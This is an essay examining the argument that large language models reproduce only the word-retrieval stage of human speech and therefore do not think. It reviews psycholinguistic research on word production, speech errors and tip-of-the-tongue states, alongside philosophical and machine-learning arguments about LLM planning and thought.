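# Do large language models reproduce only the word-retrieval stage of human speech, and would that show they do not think?

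## The argument from word retrieval to the absence of thought

A tip-of-the-tongue state is a failure to produce a word that one feels sure of knowing. For example, a woman introducing a coworker at a party knows who he is, what he works on and where he sits, but cannot recall his name. Proper nouns and the names of objects cause the most trouble, and the gap can last from a split second to hours, according to Kreuz and Roberts in *What the Tip-of-the-Tongue Phenomenon Says About Cognitive Aging*. Speaking involves steps that people normally don't notice. *Tip-of-the-Tongue States Yield Language Insights* (American Scientist, 2008) describes how people with something to say retrieve the right words from memory and then carry out the steps for producing them. The woman at the party has something to say but cannot retrieve the name she needs to say it.

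A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its basic training task is next-token prediction, which means assigning every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the text so far. In symbols, it computes p(x_{t+1} | x_1, …, x_t), where x_1 to x_t are the tokens already there. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes how a model writes by repeating this computation. The program samples a word from the predicted distribution, uses that word as input, and computes the next distribution. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, explains the same loop in plain terms in a March 2024 conversation on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

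A model gets from the text to the probabilities through a series of processing steps called layers, each of which passes its result to the next. *Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) examined three small models, each with 24 or 32 layers. At each layer, the model's state for each position in the text is a long list of numbers called an activation. Researchers can read activations, and can also copy them from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. If a model has anything like an idea of what it is about to say, the idea has to be in its activations or in text it has already written.

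People who draw a lesson from the contrast between the woman and the program reason roughly like this:

1. Before a person speaks, she settles what to express, and then she retrieves words for it.
2. Next-token prediction reproduces the retrieval of words, and nothing that corresponds to settling what to express.
3. Thought belongs to settling what to express, and not to retrieving words.
4. Therefore language models do not think.

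Psycholinguists, who study how people produce and understand language, call the first step conceptual preparation. Its output, which is not yet in words, is called the message. Finding the words is called word retrieval. Premise 2, the stage claim, is about mechanism, so experiments on speakers and on models can count for or against it. Experiments alone can't establish the last line, the no-thought conclusion, because it also depends on premise 3, which is about what thought is.

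Premise 3 also has to be stronger than it first looks, because the conclusion follows only if nothing can think without a step that comes before word retrieval. Even if people do all their thinking before they find their words, that would show only that models lack the human arrangement, which few people dispute.

The stage claim is that models reproduce word retrieval but not conceptual preparation. The argument depends only on the second part, and the first is doubtful. Cuskley and colleagues, in the 2024 paper *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition*, see no overlap in mechanism between models and human language, which would rule out even a shared retrieval stage. Cárdenas Piepereit, who borrows the tip-of-the-tongue state for model research "as an analogy only", notes that a language model lacks the separate step in which, according to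 the standard theories, speakers recover a word's form. Someone could accept both points and still argue for premises 2 and 3.

One can also hold either claim without the other. *LLMs and the ZPD* (2026) treats text completion as a good model of "primitive thinking" and holds that people would still have to teach the models to think with symbols. On that view, the models lack something, but what they do is already a kind of thought. In *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, Stoljar and Zhang (2024) conclude that ChatGPT has no thought, but they do not mention stages of speech. They argue that thinkers are by nature rational and that ChatGPT does not respond correctly to its evidence.

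### Who has argued this way

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument in scholarly form. It starts from the tip-of-the-tongue state, claims that large language models reproduce only the word-retrieval stage of speech, and concludes that they do not think. People make this argument mostly in blog posts and interviews, and the academic versions each defend a part of it.

The most explicit statement of this argument is a short 2025 post, Intentism's *Human Intention vs LLMs*. Human speakers have intentions behind their words, but the post concedes that models with a "deep reasoning mode", which write out intermediate steps before they answer, now offer something similar. It then presents the tip-of-the-tongue state as the one remaining difference. It argues that a person can have a concept in mind without the word for it, so people can think outside language, "whereas all the indications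 seem to suggest that LLMs cannot". The post lists no such indications. This omission matters because the tip-of-the-tongue state is evidence about people. It supports premise 1, and perhaps premise 3, but does not show what happens in a model's layers.

Brice Tebbs, in the 2024 blog post *Do LLMs talk the way humans do?*, comes closer to a reason. He sometimes starts a sentence and finds at the end that he has forgotten the word he wanted. He may substitute another, but he knows it is wrong. He writes that a language model can always choose a next word and will never have the idea that it should have chosen another. The first claim is true by construction, because a probability distribution always has something to sample, but the second does not follow. The fact that a program must emit a token at every step does not show whether its activations carry information that the token is a poor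 fit.

LeCun is the best-known researcher to defend something like premises 1 and 2. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that people plan an answer at a level more abstract than any language, so a bilingual person thinking about a mathematical concept has the same thought whether they express it in French or English. He said a model instead retrieves its answer from accumulated knowledge and will "spit out one token after the other without planning the answer", like someone who replies automatically while absorbed in a task. In a later talk, which Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises, he added that a model runs through a fixed number of layers for each token, so a hard word gets no more computation than an easy one, while people think longer about hard questions. The computation per token is fixed, but a model can do more computation for the whole answer by writing out its reasoning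 first. A thousand tokens of reasoning take a thousand passes through the layers, and the reasoning modes that Intentism concedes work this way. Brown University (2026) reports that LeCun still argues planning needs a different kind of system, one that predicts the state of the world after an action.

Neuroscience provides separate support for the argument. Evelina Fedorenko, who studies the brain's language areas, told Quanta Magazine in *The Polyglot Neuroscientist Resolving How the Brain Parses Language* (2025) that a speaker starts from a "fuzzy thought" and searches a store of words and constructions for a way to express it. The store is the brain's language network, which she likens to early language models, and the thinking happens outside it. The essayist Benjamin Riley builds on this research in an article for The Verge. Slashdot's *'AI Can't Think'* quotes his premise that human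 thinking is largely independent of human language, from which he infers that better modelling of language is unlikely to produce an intelligence like ours. *The Larger Language Mistake* disputes, with reason, the step from the brain to the machine. Fedorenko's network handles chunks of eight to ten words at most and responds to well-formed nonsense as strongly as to sense. A current model that keeps track of a long document does something that, by her description, this network cannot. The separation of language and thought in the brain also doesn't establish what a single artificial network has learned from having to predict text of every kind.

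Jahrens and Martinetz (2025) come closest to a formal version of the argument in *Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It*. They treat the question of whether models think as the question of whether a model's output puts into words planning that has already taken place inside it, and they answer no. In their example, a user asks a chatbot to pick an option in rock paper scissors and keep it secret, and the chatbot replies that it has picked. If it had, the probabilities for its next answer should concentrate on one option. In a conversation where ChatGPT-4 had announced a decision, they sampled three continuations from the same point and got different choices.

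They define a thought as hidden information that influences the output and is not a deterministic function of the visible input. They measure it as conditional mutual information, I(State_t ; Y_t | X_1, …, X_t), which is how much the model's internal state at step t reveals about the output Y_t to someone who already has the whole text X_1 to X_t. In a standard model the text fixes the state completely, State_t = f(X_1, …, X_t), so the state reveals nothing further and the quantity is zero.

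The derivation is correct, but it does not show that models reproduce only the word-retrieval stage of speech. A model could work out a detailed plan from the prompt, hold it in its activations for a hundred tokens and write accordingly, and the quantity would still be zero, because anyone with the text and the model could recompute the plan. The proof excludes a private choice that the conversation does not already determine. Jahrens and Martinetz also argue that because a model is trained to match the spread of continuations across all the people who might have written the text, training does not reward settling on one. This argument is strong for rock paper scissors, where the choice is arbitrary, but much weaker where the question points to one answer, a case they allow for. They also accept that a hidden written chain of reasoning lets a model make a decision and build on it, though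 the decision must be put into language.

### Where the premises are open to dispute

Some researchers who study writing question Premise 1. *Text Production and Comprehension by Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Dux Speltz, 2025), a workshop report by psycholinguists and AI researchers, cites studies that timed writers closely. These studies found that the intervals were often too short for explicit, rule-based decisions and that writers produced coherent text without stopping to think. According to the report, it is at least plausible that much of the process is implicit and associative, in a way that may parallel what happens in a program like ChatGPT. These findings count against the idea that writers consciously plan each move, but less against the idea that speakers prepare a message for each clause before uttering it, since that preparation might take very little time and no attention.

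The notation in *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue* (Utting, Giulianelli and Sinclair, 2026) makes premise 2 more precise. Take a sentence that begins "My boss confirmed". A language model samples a continuation a from p(a | c), where c is the context, and the result might be about craziness, a rescheduled meeting or a request for time off. A speaker has already decided what she wants to convey, a goal g, and chooses from p(a | c, g), which the researchers note is not a standard language model. Her options might be "that we were absolutely crazy", "that we were wildly off the mark" or "that our decision made no sense", which all serve the same goal. In recorded dialogue, people's choices were easiest to predict when the researchers compared each utterance with other ways of achieving the same goal, which is decent evidence for premise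 1.

So g is missing from the formula for next-token prediction. The main objection to the stage claim is that g may still be present in the computation, since the task specifies only what the model must output and not what it has to work out to produce it. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, grants that models train on text alone, with no direct evidence of what the writers had in mind. But a good guess about the next word depends on who is writing and why. He surveys findings that models infer such properties from the context and represent them, and that these representations influence the text that follows as a speaker's intentions would. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of neural networks, is blunter in an interview quoted in *LLMs and the ZPD*, where he says that by training a system to be really good at prediction, "you're actually forcing it to understand".

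A July 2026 experiment shows how little one can infer from the task. In *Production and Perception in LLMs*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) start from the view that people select and encode a message, whereas models lack communicative intentions in the traditional sense and use the same mechanism for reading and writing. They had the model Llama-3.1-8B write poems on 1,089 animals and pairs of animals. They then fed it the same poems again, after either a reworded request for a poem or a request to rate one, and compared the probabilities it gave to each token. The reworded request shifted these probabilities by 0.010 on average, and the rating request by 0.034. With more prompts, the ratio of the second shift to the first fell to about 1.8, but the effect appeared in all five models they tried. The same mechanism can therefore behave differently as a writer and as a reader. These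 results don't show that the model contains a message, since finding one would require examining its activations.

### Three senses of thought

Premise 3 depends on the word "think", which has at least three meanings. It can mean having states with content, such as the belief that it rained or the wish to introduce a colleague. It can mean reasoning, which is moving from one such state to another because of what they are about. It can also mean being conscious of all this, so that there is something it is like to be thinking. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, distinguish these meanings. They count beliefs, desires and judgements as thoughts, reserve "thinking" for the transitions between thoughts, and assume that thinking can be entirely nonconscious. They also divide the transitions into inference, which can be rational or irrational, and mere association, where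 one idea brings up another. They conclude that language models, if they think at all, think by association.

Other definitions almost settle the question before anyone examines a model. The writer James Somers, whose essay Cal Newport's *When it Comes to AI* discusses, defines thinking as using a compressed model of the world to predict what will happen. By that definition next-token prediction already looks much like thought, whereas by Jahrens and Martinetz's it could not be thought, however clever the output.

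The woman at the party is a persuasive example because she thinks in all of these senses at once. She has a particular man in mind, she may go through the alphabet looking for his initial, and she is painfully aware that she can't recall his name. Premise 3 reads most naturally as a claim about content, since a message is a state with content that comes before the words. On that reading, the conclusion that models do not think depends on something researchers can look for in a model. Someone who uses "thought" to mean consciousness needs a further premise, that only a being that prepares messages can be conscious, and the tip-of-the-tongue state does not support that premise.

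## How speakers get from an intention to a word

Most of the evidence on the two steps in premise 1, deciding what to express and retrieving words for it, comes from picture naming, a much simpler task than conversation. Volunteers see a drawing of an object on a screen and name it as fast as they can while a microphone records when they start speaking. Because the drawing largely determines what they have to say, the task provides more evidence about how people find words than about how they decide what to express.

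Picture naming shows that something comes between seeing and speaking. In 1885 James McKeen Cattell found that people took about twice as long to name 100 drawings as to read the 100 printed names aloud. Neither practice nor the look of the drawings explained the gap. Paul Fraisse later found that people took an average of 619 milliseconds (ms) to name a small circle "circle", but 453 ms to read the same shape as the letter "oh". The usual explanation is that a printed word or letter leads straight to its sounds, whereas a drawing first has to activate a concept, which then leads to the word.

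### One drawing, stage by stage

In *Producing spoken language*, the Dutch psycholinguist Willem Levelt divides the process of turning an intention into speech into stages, each of which works on the output of the one before. Suppose the drawing shows a sheep.

| Stage | What enters | What leaves | Time after the drawing appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual preparation | The sight of the drawing and the task of naming it | The concept SHEEP, which here is the whole message | 0–200 ms |
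| Lemma selection | The concept SHEEP | The lemma *sheep*, a noun with its grammar but without its sounds | 200–275 ms |
| Word-form encoding | The lemma | One syllable made of three sounds, sh-ee-p | 275–455 ms |
| Phonetic encoding and articulation | The syllable | Movements of the tongue, lips and larynx | From 455 ms; the voice starts at about 600 ms |
| Self-monitoring | The speaker's inner and audible speech | A correction, if she notices a mistake | Alongside the other stages |

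In conversation, conceptual preparation starts with macroplanning, which means deciding what to say next, given what one wants to achieve and what the listener already knows. Microplanning then gives each piece of information a form that language can express. One of Levelt's examples is a picture of a house with a tree beside it. The speaker can say that the tree is to the left of the house or that the house is to the right of the tree, and has to choose which one to use as the reference point. Naming the sheep requires a smaller choice of the same kind, between "animal", "sheep" and "ewe". People usually choose the middle level, "sheep", but a farmer separating ewes from rams would say "ewe".

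The resulting message consists of lexical concepts, concepts the speaker's language has words for. English has no single word for the concept of a dead tree, so a message about one has to combine two lexical concepts. Some of the message's content also depends on the language. English speakers have to decide whether an event is in the past or the present before they can choose a verb form, while speakers of Chinese or Javanese do not. Tzeltal, a Mayan language, has a single concept where English has left and right. So a message already suits one language better than another, which complicates LeCun's picture of a plan more abstract than any language.

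The next stage, selecting a lemma, depends on activation. In models of speakers, activation is a single number for how strongly a concept or word is excited, whereas for language models the term means a long list of numbers. The concept SHEEP passes activation to related concepts such as GOAT and LLAMA, and every active concept passes some on to its lemma. Once the speaker selects a lemma, she can use its grammar to build the sentence. In Dutch, for example, selecting the lemma for *schaap* (sheep) determines that the article is *het*, whereas *geit* (goat) takes *de*.

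In Levelt's theory, a word's sounds become available only after the speaker has selected its lemma. People produce common words such as "mouth" faster than rarer ones such as "moth", and experiments trace the difference to retrieving the form, not to selecting the lemma. The speaker then arranges the sounds into syllables, working from the beginning of the word to the end. Antje Meyer demonstrated this with Dutch volunteers who learned pairs of words and had to say the second word when they saw the first. They answered faster when all the answers in a set shared their first syllable, as "loner", "local" and "lotus" do in English. A shared last syllable, as in "murder", "ponder" and "boulder", did not help. Speakers can't store a word already divided into syllables, because the boundaries depend on the words around it. "Select us", for instance, is pronounced *se-lec-tus*.

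Speakers probably pronounce the syllables by drawing on a store of practised movements. About 500 syllables make up 80 percent of what speakers of English or Dutch say, although both languages have more than 10,000. Meanwhile, speakers monitor their own speech with the system they use to understand other people, so they may catch a wrong word before saying it. In connected speech, all these stages run at once on different parts of the sentence, though researchers disagree about how far ahead people plan.

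### Where the times come from

Indefrey and Levelt (2004), in *The spatial and temporal signatures of word production components*, combined 82 brain-imaging experiments with studies of timing. Peter Indefrey updated the estimates in 2011, and the table uses his updated figures, which are less certain than they look. *Lexical Planning in Sentence Production Is Highly Incremental* reports that the stages overlapped in the 2004 version, with lemma selection at 175–250 ms and form encoding at 217–530 ms. *ERP topographic analyses from concept to articulation in word production studies* notes that the updated estimates assume a naming time of about 600 ms, which even young adults often exceed. Some other groups take well over a second. The estimates can't simply be scaled up in proportion for slower speakers, because a slow speaker may spend all the extra time on one stage.

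Many of the early estimates came from tasks in which people judged words instead of only naming things. In a 1998 experiment by Miranda van Turennout, Peter Hagoort and Colin Brown, Dutch volunteers looked at a picture and used the grammatical gender of its name to decide which hand to respond with, and the name's first sound to decide whether to respond. Electrical recordings showed that even when the first sound meant they should not respond, their brains briefly prepared to move the correct hand. The gender had become available about 40 ms before the sound. This is good evidence that speakers can retrieve a word's grammar before its sound, but people don't normally classify a noun's gender before they say it.

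*Riding the Lexical Speedway*, a critical review, concludes that the data behind the 2004 estimates are not enough to establish when speakers select a word. Indefrey, however, reviews later experiments in *The neurocognition of language production*, a collection edited by Costa and Strijkers (2012), and finds that they largely confirm the time course, with minor changes. But *Validity of chronometric TMS for probing the time-course of word production* (2023) reports that disrupting the frontal cortex with magnetic pulses had an effect at 450 to 500 ms, somewhat later than the 355 to 455 ms that Indefrey's update allows for arranging syllables.

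*The cortical dynamics of speaking*, an opinion paper, questions whether the stages of producing a word happen strictly in sequence, and one 2017 experiment found brain activity related to both words and their sounds within 200 ms. However, *Electrophysiology*, a textbook chapter, describes single-trial recordings in which activity overlapped a good deal in sensory areas but much less in areas involved in producing words. If all the stages happened at the same time, activity in the word-production areas should have overlapped a good deal too.

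### A rule for selecting words

Ardi Roelofs turned lemma selection into a computer model, WEAVER, whose later version is WEAVER++. In each small step of time, the chance of selecting a lemma is its activation divided by the summed activation of all the candidates. Psychologists call this the Luce ratio, after R. Duncan Luce, who proposed it as a general rule of choice in 1959:

P(selecting word i at step t) = a_i(t) / Σ_j a_j(t)

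Here a_i(t) is the activation of word i at step t, and the sum runs over every candidate j. Suppose the drawing of the sheep gives *sheep* an activation of 0.6, *goat* 0.3 and *llama* 0.1. These add up to 1, so the chances are 60, 30 and 10 percent. (A language model turns its scores into probabilities by a similar division.)

If this rule alone chose words, people would call a sheep a goat three times in ten. But Levelt (1993) cites a count of 200,000 words of recorded speech that contained only 86 wrongly selected words and 105 other slips, or about one error per thousand words. WEAVER++ therefore checks whether each word it retrieves expresses the intended concept. If *goat* comes up for the concept SHEEP, the program rejects it and tries again at the next step. The original version of the model never selects a wrong word.

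With the check in place, the ratio determines how long the speaker takes. The chance that she selects *sheep* at the first step is 0.6, and the chance that she fails once and then succeeds is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. On average she needs 1/0.6, or about 1.67, steps. If a step lasts 25 ms, selection takes about 42 ms. When the model runs, the activations change between steps and so does the chance of success, but the program calculates the expected time in the same way.

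Suppose she hears someone say "goat" as the drawing appears, and this raises the activation of *goat* from 0.3 to 0.5. The sum is now 1.2, the chance of selecting *sheep* falls to 0.5, and the average rises to two steps, or 50 ms. She still says "sheep", but on average 8 ms later, so a word she never says can affect how quickly she names the drawing.

A spoken "chair" would also add to the sum. If it gave *chair* an activation of 0.2, the total would again be 1.2 and the delay would be the same, yet in experiments "goat" slows people more. The usual explanation is that *goat* receives activation from both the drawing and the spoken word, while *chair* receives it only from the spoken word. But this affects the ratio only if some words don't count as candidates. If the sum includes just *sheep* and the word she hears, the chance is 0.6/1.1, or 0.55, with "goat" and 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, with "chair".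 Restricting the candidates has some independent support, since distractors interfere most when they are among the names people have to use elsewhere in the experiment.

### What distractors do to naming

Experimenters call this method picture-word interference. They present a word with the drawing and tell people to ignore the word. In 1984, Wilhelm Glaser and Franz-Josef Düngelhoff used printed words and varied the interval between the word and the drawing. Words related in meaning to the drawing slowed naming more than unrelated words did, and the difference was largest when the word and drawing appeared at the same time. Roelofs's model fits their data closely. Stephen Lupker had already found that the effect requires shared meaning, and that a mere association, like that between wool and a sheep, doesn't produce it.

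Herbert Schriefers, Antje Meyer and Levelt (1990) used spoken words to compare the effects of meaning and sound. Dutch speakers named drawings while they heard a word that was related in meaning, similar in sound or unrelated. For a drawing of a sheep, English equivalents would be "goat", "sheet" and "chair". The word began 150 ms before the drawing appeared, at the same moment, or 150 ms after it. Words related in meaning slowed naming only when they began 150 ms early. Words similar in sound had no effect at that point, but they sped up naming when they began with the drawing or 150 ms after it.

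The three researchers also ran a version in which people pressed a button to report whether they had seen the drawing before. Related words no longer slowed them, which suggests that the delay comes from finding a word for the object, not from recognising it.

The experiment found a period in which only meaning had an effect, followed by one in which only sound did, as we would expect if people select a lemma first and retrieve its form afterwards. This is strong evidence for the order of the two steps, but weaker evidence that the first finishes before the second begins, because the experiment sampled only three points in time, 150 ms apart, and could have missed a short overlap.

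Some newer theories reject the idea that related words compete. In these theories, speakers take the first word that is good enough, and the strength of the other candidates doesn't slow them. Interference can then come from learning. Each time someone says "chair", the features that chairs share with couches become slightly less effective at activating "couch", so that word takes longer the next time. This explains well why naming one piece of furniture slows people when they name another several pictures later, but it less obviously explains why merely overhearing a related word slows them.

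### Slips of the tongue and Dell's model

Speech errors point to the same two steps. In 1895 Rudolf Meringer and Karl Mayer published a collection of German slips of the tongue. In some, the wrong word resembled the right one in meaning, such as *Ihre* (your) for *meine* (my). In others, it resembled the right one in form, such as *Studien* (studies) for *Stunden* (hours). If people went from meaning to sound in a single step, we would have little reason to expect these two kinds of error.

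In the 1970s Merrill Garrett found a similar division among exchange errors. Words that trade places, as in "he left it and forgot it behind", can be some distance apart and usually belong to the same grammatical category. Sounds usually trade places between nearby words, as in "rack pat" for "pack rat", regardless of the words' categories. Garrett concluded that speakers assign words to grammatical roles at one level and put sounds in order at another.

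Collections of slips depend on what listeners notice, however. Indefrey imagines a football commentator who means to call Ronaldo "the Brazilian". If he says "the Argentinean" by mistake, people will notice, but if he says "the South American", probably nobody will.

Gary Dell built a computer model to reproduce how often people make each kind of slip. It has layers for features of meaning, words and speech sounds. Like WEAVER++, it first selects a word and then retrieves its sounds. But in WEAVER++, activation reaches a word's sounds only after the word is selected, and none returns from the sounds to the lemmas. In Dell's model, activation flows to the sounds of every active word even before one is selected, and it also flows back.

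The feedback explains why people who mean "cat" say "rat" more often than one would expect if slips of meaning and slips of sound were independent. In Dell's model, *cat* receives activation from features such as "animate" and "mammal", which also activate *rat* and *dog*. *Cat* then activates its three sounds, and the vowel and final *t* send activation back to every word that contains them, including *rat* and *mat*. *Rat* therefore receives activation from both the shared features and the shared sounds, while *dog* and *mat* each receive it from only one of these sources. When the sentence needs a word, the model selects whichever has the most activation, so with a little random noise it will select *rat* by mistake more often than *dog* or *mat*.

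Feedback also explains why slips produce real words, such as "mat", more often than non-words, such as "gat". Dell and his colleagues later reproduced the naming errors of a varied group of patients with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. They did so by adjusting only two settings of the healthy model: the strength of the connections and how quickly activation fades.

Levelt and Roelofs explain the same errors without feedback. A speaker checks her inner speech before she says it aloud, and she is more likely to miss "rat" than "mat" because "rat" fits the topic. Similarly, she is more likely to miss an error that forms a real word than one that forms a non-word. Experiments have shown that people can adjust what they check for, which gives this explanation some independent support. But part of the explanation now depends on a monitor that the theory describes in less detail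 than lemma selection.

The two models make different predictions about whether a word that is active but not selected activates its own sounds, as *goat* might when someone names a sheep. Levelt and colleagues tested this in 1991 by playing people a word just before they named a drawing and asking them to decide whether the word was real. If the sounds of *goat* were active, responses to a similar-sounding word like "goal" should have been affected. Only responses to "goat" itself were. Dell and Padraig O'Seaghdha replied that an interactive model predicts only a very small effect on "goal", because *goat* gets a fraction of the activation of *sheep*, and "goal" gets a fraction of the activation of *goat*. If each fraction is a third, "goal" gets a ninth of the activation of *sheep*, which an experiment could easily miss.

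Later experiments did find the effect in one special case, near-synonyms. A person naming a picture of a couch also activates the sounds of "sofa". Levelt suggested that the speaker sometimes selects both lemmas when two words serve equally well, which would also explain why people blend "close" and "near" into "clear" but hardly ever blend the names of two different animals. The finding shows that the sounds of an unspoken word can become active, which strict versions of his theory ruled out. It does not show that this happens for every word that comes to mind.

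The models also represent concepts differently. Dell's model builds a concept from features, while Roelofs's gives each concept its own node. Since a sheep has all the features of an animal, its features make "animal" a suitable word as well as "sheep". A model that uses only features therefore needs an extra mechanism to avoid the more general word, which people rarely use by mistake. Giving each concept its own node avoids this problem, though some researchers hold that feature-based networks had solved it by the late 1980s.

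### Caramazza's case against lemmas

Alfonso Caramazza rejects the step between concept and form. In the model he proposed in 1997, a word's meaning directly activates its spoken and written forms. The word's grammar is in a separate network connected to both forms, so a speaker can reach the sounds without going through it.

His main evidence comes from people with brain damage. One patient would look at an object and say the name of something related, but write the correct name. Another made such errors only in writing. Caramazza and Argye Hillis also described two patients who had trouble with verbs, one only when speaking and the other only when writing. A lemma contains a word's grammar but not its sounds or letters, so people should use the same lemma whether they speak or write, and damage to it should impair both. These patients had trouble with only one, which makes sense if the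 spoken and written forms of a word each have their own connections to meaning and grammar.

Defenders of lemmas reply that the damage may lie in the connections between the lemma and one of the two forms. This is possible, but then such patients provide no support for lemmas, and Caramazza's model explains them with one layer fewer. Both sides also cite tip-of-the-tongue states, in which Italian speakers can often give the gender of a noun when they cannot recall its sounds.

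Other evidence favours lemmas, although not decisively. Italians who say *lasagna* when they mean *lavagna*, a blackboard, replace one feminine noun with another, and such errors almost always preserve gender. We would expect this if people settle a word's grammar before its sounds. But a speaker who has planned the feminine article *la* might favour a feminine noun on either theory. David Kemmerer's review of imaging and brain-damage studies places the selection of lexical concepts in the front part of the left temporal lobe and the retrieval of lemmas in its middle gyrus. The different locations suggest different steps, provided that the tasks in those studies isolate one step from the other, which is hard to guarantee.

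The dispute is partly about what a lemma is. Levelt first used the term for a unit that combined a word's meaning with its grammar, and later for the grammar alone. The narrower definition makes the lemma easier to distinguish from a concept but gives it a smaller role. Premise 1 does not depend on the outcome, because speakers also go from meaning to form in Caramazza's model. Lemmas add an intermediate stage, at which the speaker has chosen a word but does not yet have its sounds.

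### Where the theories agree

Indefrey notes that Dell, Caramazza and Levelt all distinguish levels of meaning, form and articulation. In all three accounts, speakers start from a meaning and use it to find a word, and related words become active along the way. Researchers also broadly agree that a later stage starts before an earlier one has finished the whole sentence, which Levelt calls incremental production. They disagree about how much the stages overlap and influence one another. Nozari wrote in a 2020 chapter that no single model yet covered the whole process, from features of meaning to the timing of movements, in enough detail to map it onto the brain.

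The agreement about conceptual preparation is limited. Computer models of word production begin with a concept that is already active, which the experimenter supplies by choosing the picture, so they do not explain how a speaker decides to mention the sheep. Ten years after his 1989 book *Speaking* set out the theory, Levelt wrote that working models of this first stage had hardly advanced and that most of the progress had come from engineers building programs to generate text.

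## What remains when a word is on the tip of the tongue

Naming a drawing usually takes well under a second, so speakers can't observe the steps between the concept and the word. A tip-of-the-tongue state interrupts the process partway, often for long enough that a researcher can ask the person what she already knows about the word. In 1890 William James described the experience as "a gap that is intensely active". It seems to point towards the missing name, and if someone suggests a wrong one, the person can tell at once that it doesn't fit. *A Review of the Tip-of-the-Tongue Experience* (Alan Brown, 1991) reports that people have the experience about once a week and, about half the time, find the word before the feeling passes.

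### Brown and McNeill's experiment

Brown and McNeill, in *The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon* (1966), began by watching for the state in themselves. One of them, trying to remember the name of a relative's street, thought of Congress, Corinth and Concord. The street was Cornish. All four names begin with "Co" and have two syllables, with the stress on the first. But a few matches like this could arise by chance. Several months of watching themselves and asking friends produced fewer than a dozen good cases, so they needed a way to induce the state.

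The experimenters read out dictionary definitions of 49 rare words, such as "sampan", "nepotism" and "ambergris", to 56 students at Harvard and Radcliffe. Students who could not think of the word, but felt sure they knew it and were about to remember it, raised a hand and filled in a sheet. They guessed the number of syllables and the first letter, and listed any other words that came to mind, separating those that sounded like the missing word from those with a similar meaning. The experimenters then read out the word, and the students noted whether it was the one they had been looking for.

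The students reported 360 states. Brown and McNeill called 233 of them positive, meaning that the student either recognised the word or had already recalled the one they were after. In the 127 negative states, the student rejected the word and never found another. Only the positive states could be scored, since nobody knew what word the student had been looking for in the negative states.

In the positive states, students gave the right number of syllables 57 percent of the time. The paper reports the same figure for first letters, but its breakdown adds up to 117 correct guesses out of 233, which is 50 percent. Either figure is far better than chance. Students also listed other words that came to mind. For "sampan", a flat-bottomed boat, they gave "Saipan", "Siam" and "sarong" as similar in sound, and "barge", "houseboat" and "junk" as similar in meaning. The similar-sounding words began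 with the right letter 49 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for the words similar in meaning. The similar-sounding words also matched the beginnings and ends of the missing words better than the middles.

In 36 cases, a student recalled the intended word before anyone read it out, so hearing the word could not have persuaded the student that it was the right one, as might have happened with "sampan". In those cases, 56 percent of the guessed first letters and 65 percent of the guessed syllable counts were right.

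Brown and McNeill explained their results with the word "sextant", which nine students had on the tip of their tongues. They compared memory to a deck of cards that a person can search by any feature. The definition, about a navigational instrument for measuring angles, brings up the cards for "compass" and "astrolabe". It also brings up a card with the right definition but only part of the word, perhaps its first and last letters and its two-syllable length. A second search using those fragments brings up "secant" and "sextet". Both fit the fragments, but the students knew from the meanings that neither was right. So the meaning remains available throughout the search, and people use it to check each word they find.

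In *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, Cleary and Schwartz (2025) point out a serious flaw in Brown and McNeill's experiment. Brown and McNeill never asked for guesses from students who could not recall the word but were not in the tip-of-the-tongue state, so they could not tell how much of the accuracy came from the state and how much from knowing what English words are generally like. Koriat and Lieblich (1974) added this comparison and found that people in the state did know more about the word. *Within word structure in the tip-of-the-tongue phenomenon* (1975) reports 101 partly recalled words from students who had heard definitions of four rare words. The students recalled common word endings in a way that clever guessing could not explain.

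### The gender of a missing noun

Letters and syllables are parts of a word's form. Researchers can also ask Italian speakers about a word's grammar, because every Italian noun is masculine or feminine, and for objects and abstract things the meaning doesn't indicate which. *Sasso* and *pietra* both mean "stone", but *sasso* is masculine and *pietra* is feminine. So someone who knows the gender of a noun she can't recall knows something about the word itself, not only about the thing it names.

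Vigliocco, Antonini and Garrett (1997), in *Grammatical Gender Is on the Tip of Italian Tongues*, gave definitions of 54 nouns to 60 students in Trieste. Students who could not produce a noun guessed its gender, its number of syllables and as many of its letters as they could. They then saw the word. Their guesses about gender were right 84 percent of the time when they recognised the word as the one they had been looking for, and 53 percent of the time, about chance, when they did not.

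Most masculine nouns in Italian end in *-o* and most feminine ones in *-a*, but the students did just as well on nouns whose endings gave no reliable clue to gender, getting 80 percent right. They also got 80 percent right when they had reported nothing correct about the word's sounds or length. These results suggest that they weren't working out the gender from a remembered ending. Vigliocco and colleagues concluded that speakers retrieve a word's grammar at a separate stage from its sounds, as theories with lemmas predict.

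Caramazza and Miozzo (1997), in *The relation between syntactic and phonological knowledge in lexical access*, accepted the finding but not the conclusion. In their own earlier experiment, people in a tip-of-the-tongue state had chosen the right gender 70.6 percent of the time and the right first letter, from two options, 71.8 percent of the time. They argued that such results show only that memory holds gender separately from sound. To show that speakers must go through the grammar to reach the sounds, researchers have to test whether people ever know a word's sounds without its grammar. If a speaker must select a lemma first, people who know a word's first sound should usually know its gender too, and the two kinds of knowledge should be correlated.

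They tested this with 53 Italian speakers in Padua, who had to name 152 uncommon nouns from pictures, definitions or both. The table shows how often the speakers' guesses were right.

| | Gender | First sound | Number of syllables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive states (462) | 73.8% | 28.3% | 37.2% |
| Negative states (170) | 51.8% | 7.0% | 30.5% |
| Words people said they did not know (906) | 51.2% | 10.5% | 34.1% |

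People in positive states knew more about gender and first sounds, but not about the number of syllables, where Brown and McNeill's students had done well. But people who got the first sound right were no more likely to get the gender right. The average correlation was −0.10, which was not reliably different from zero. Caramazza and Miozzo suspected that they had asked too many questions, so they ran a second experiment that asked only about gender and the first sound, and again found no positive correlation. *Information retrieval in tip of the tongue states* (2008), which criticised the analyses in earlier work, also found that speakers of English and German retrieved grammar and sound independently.

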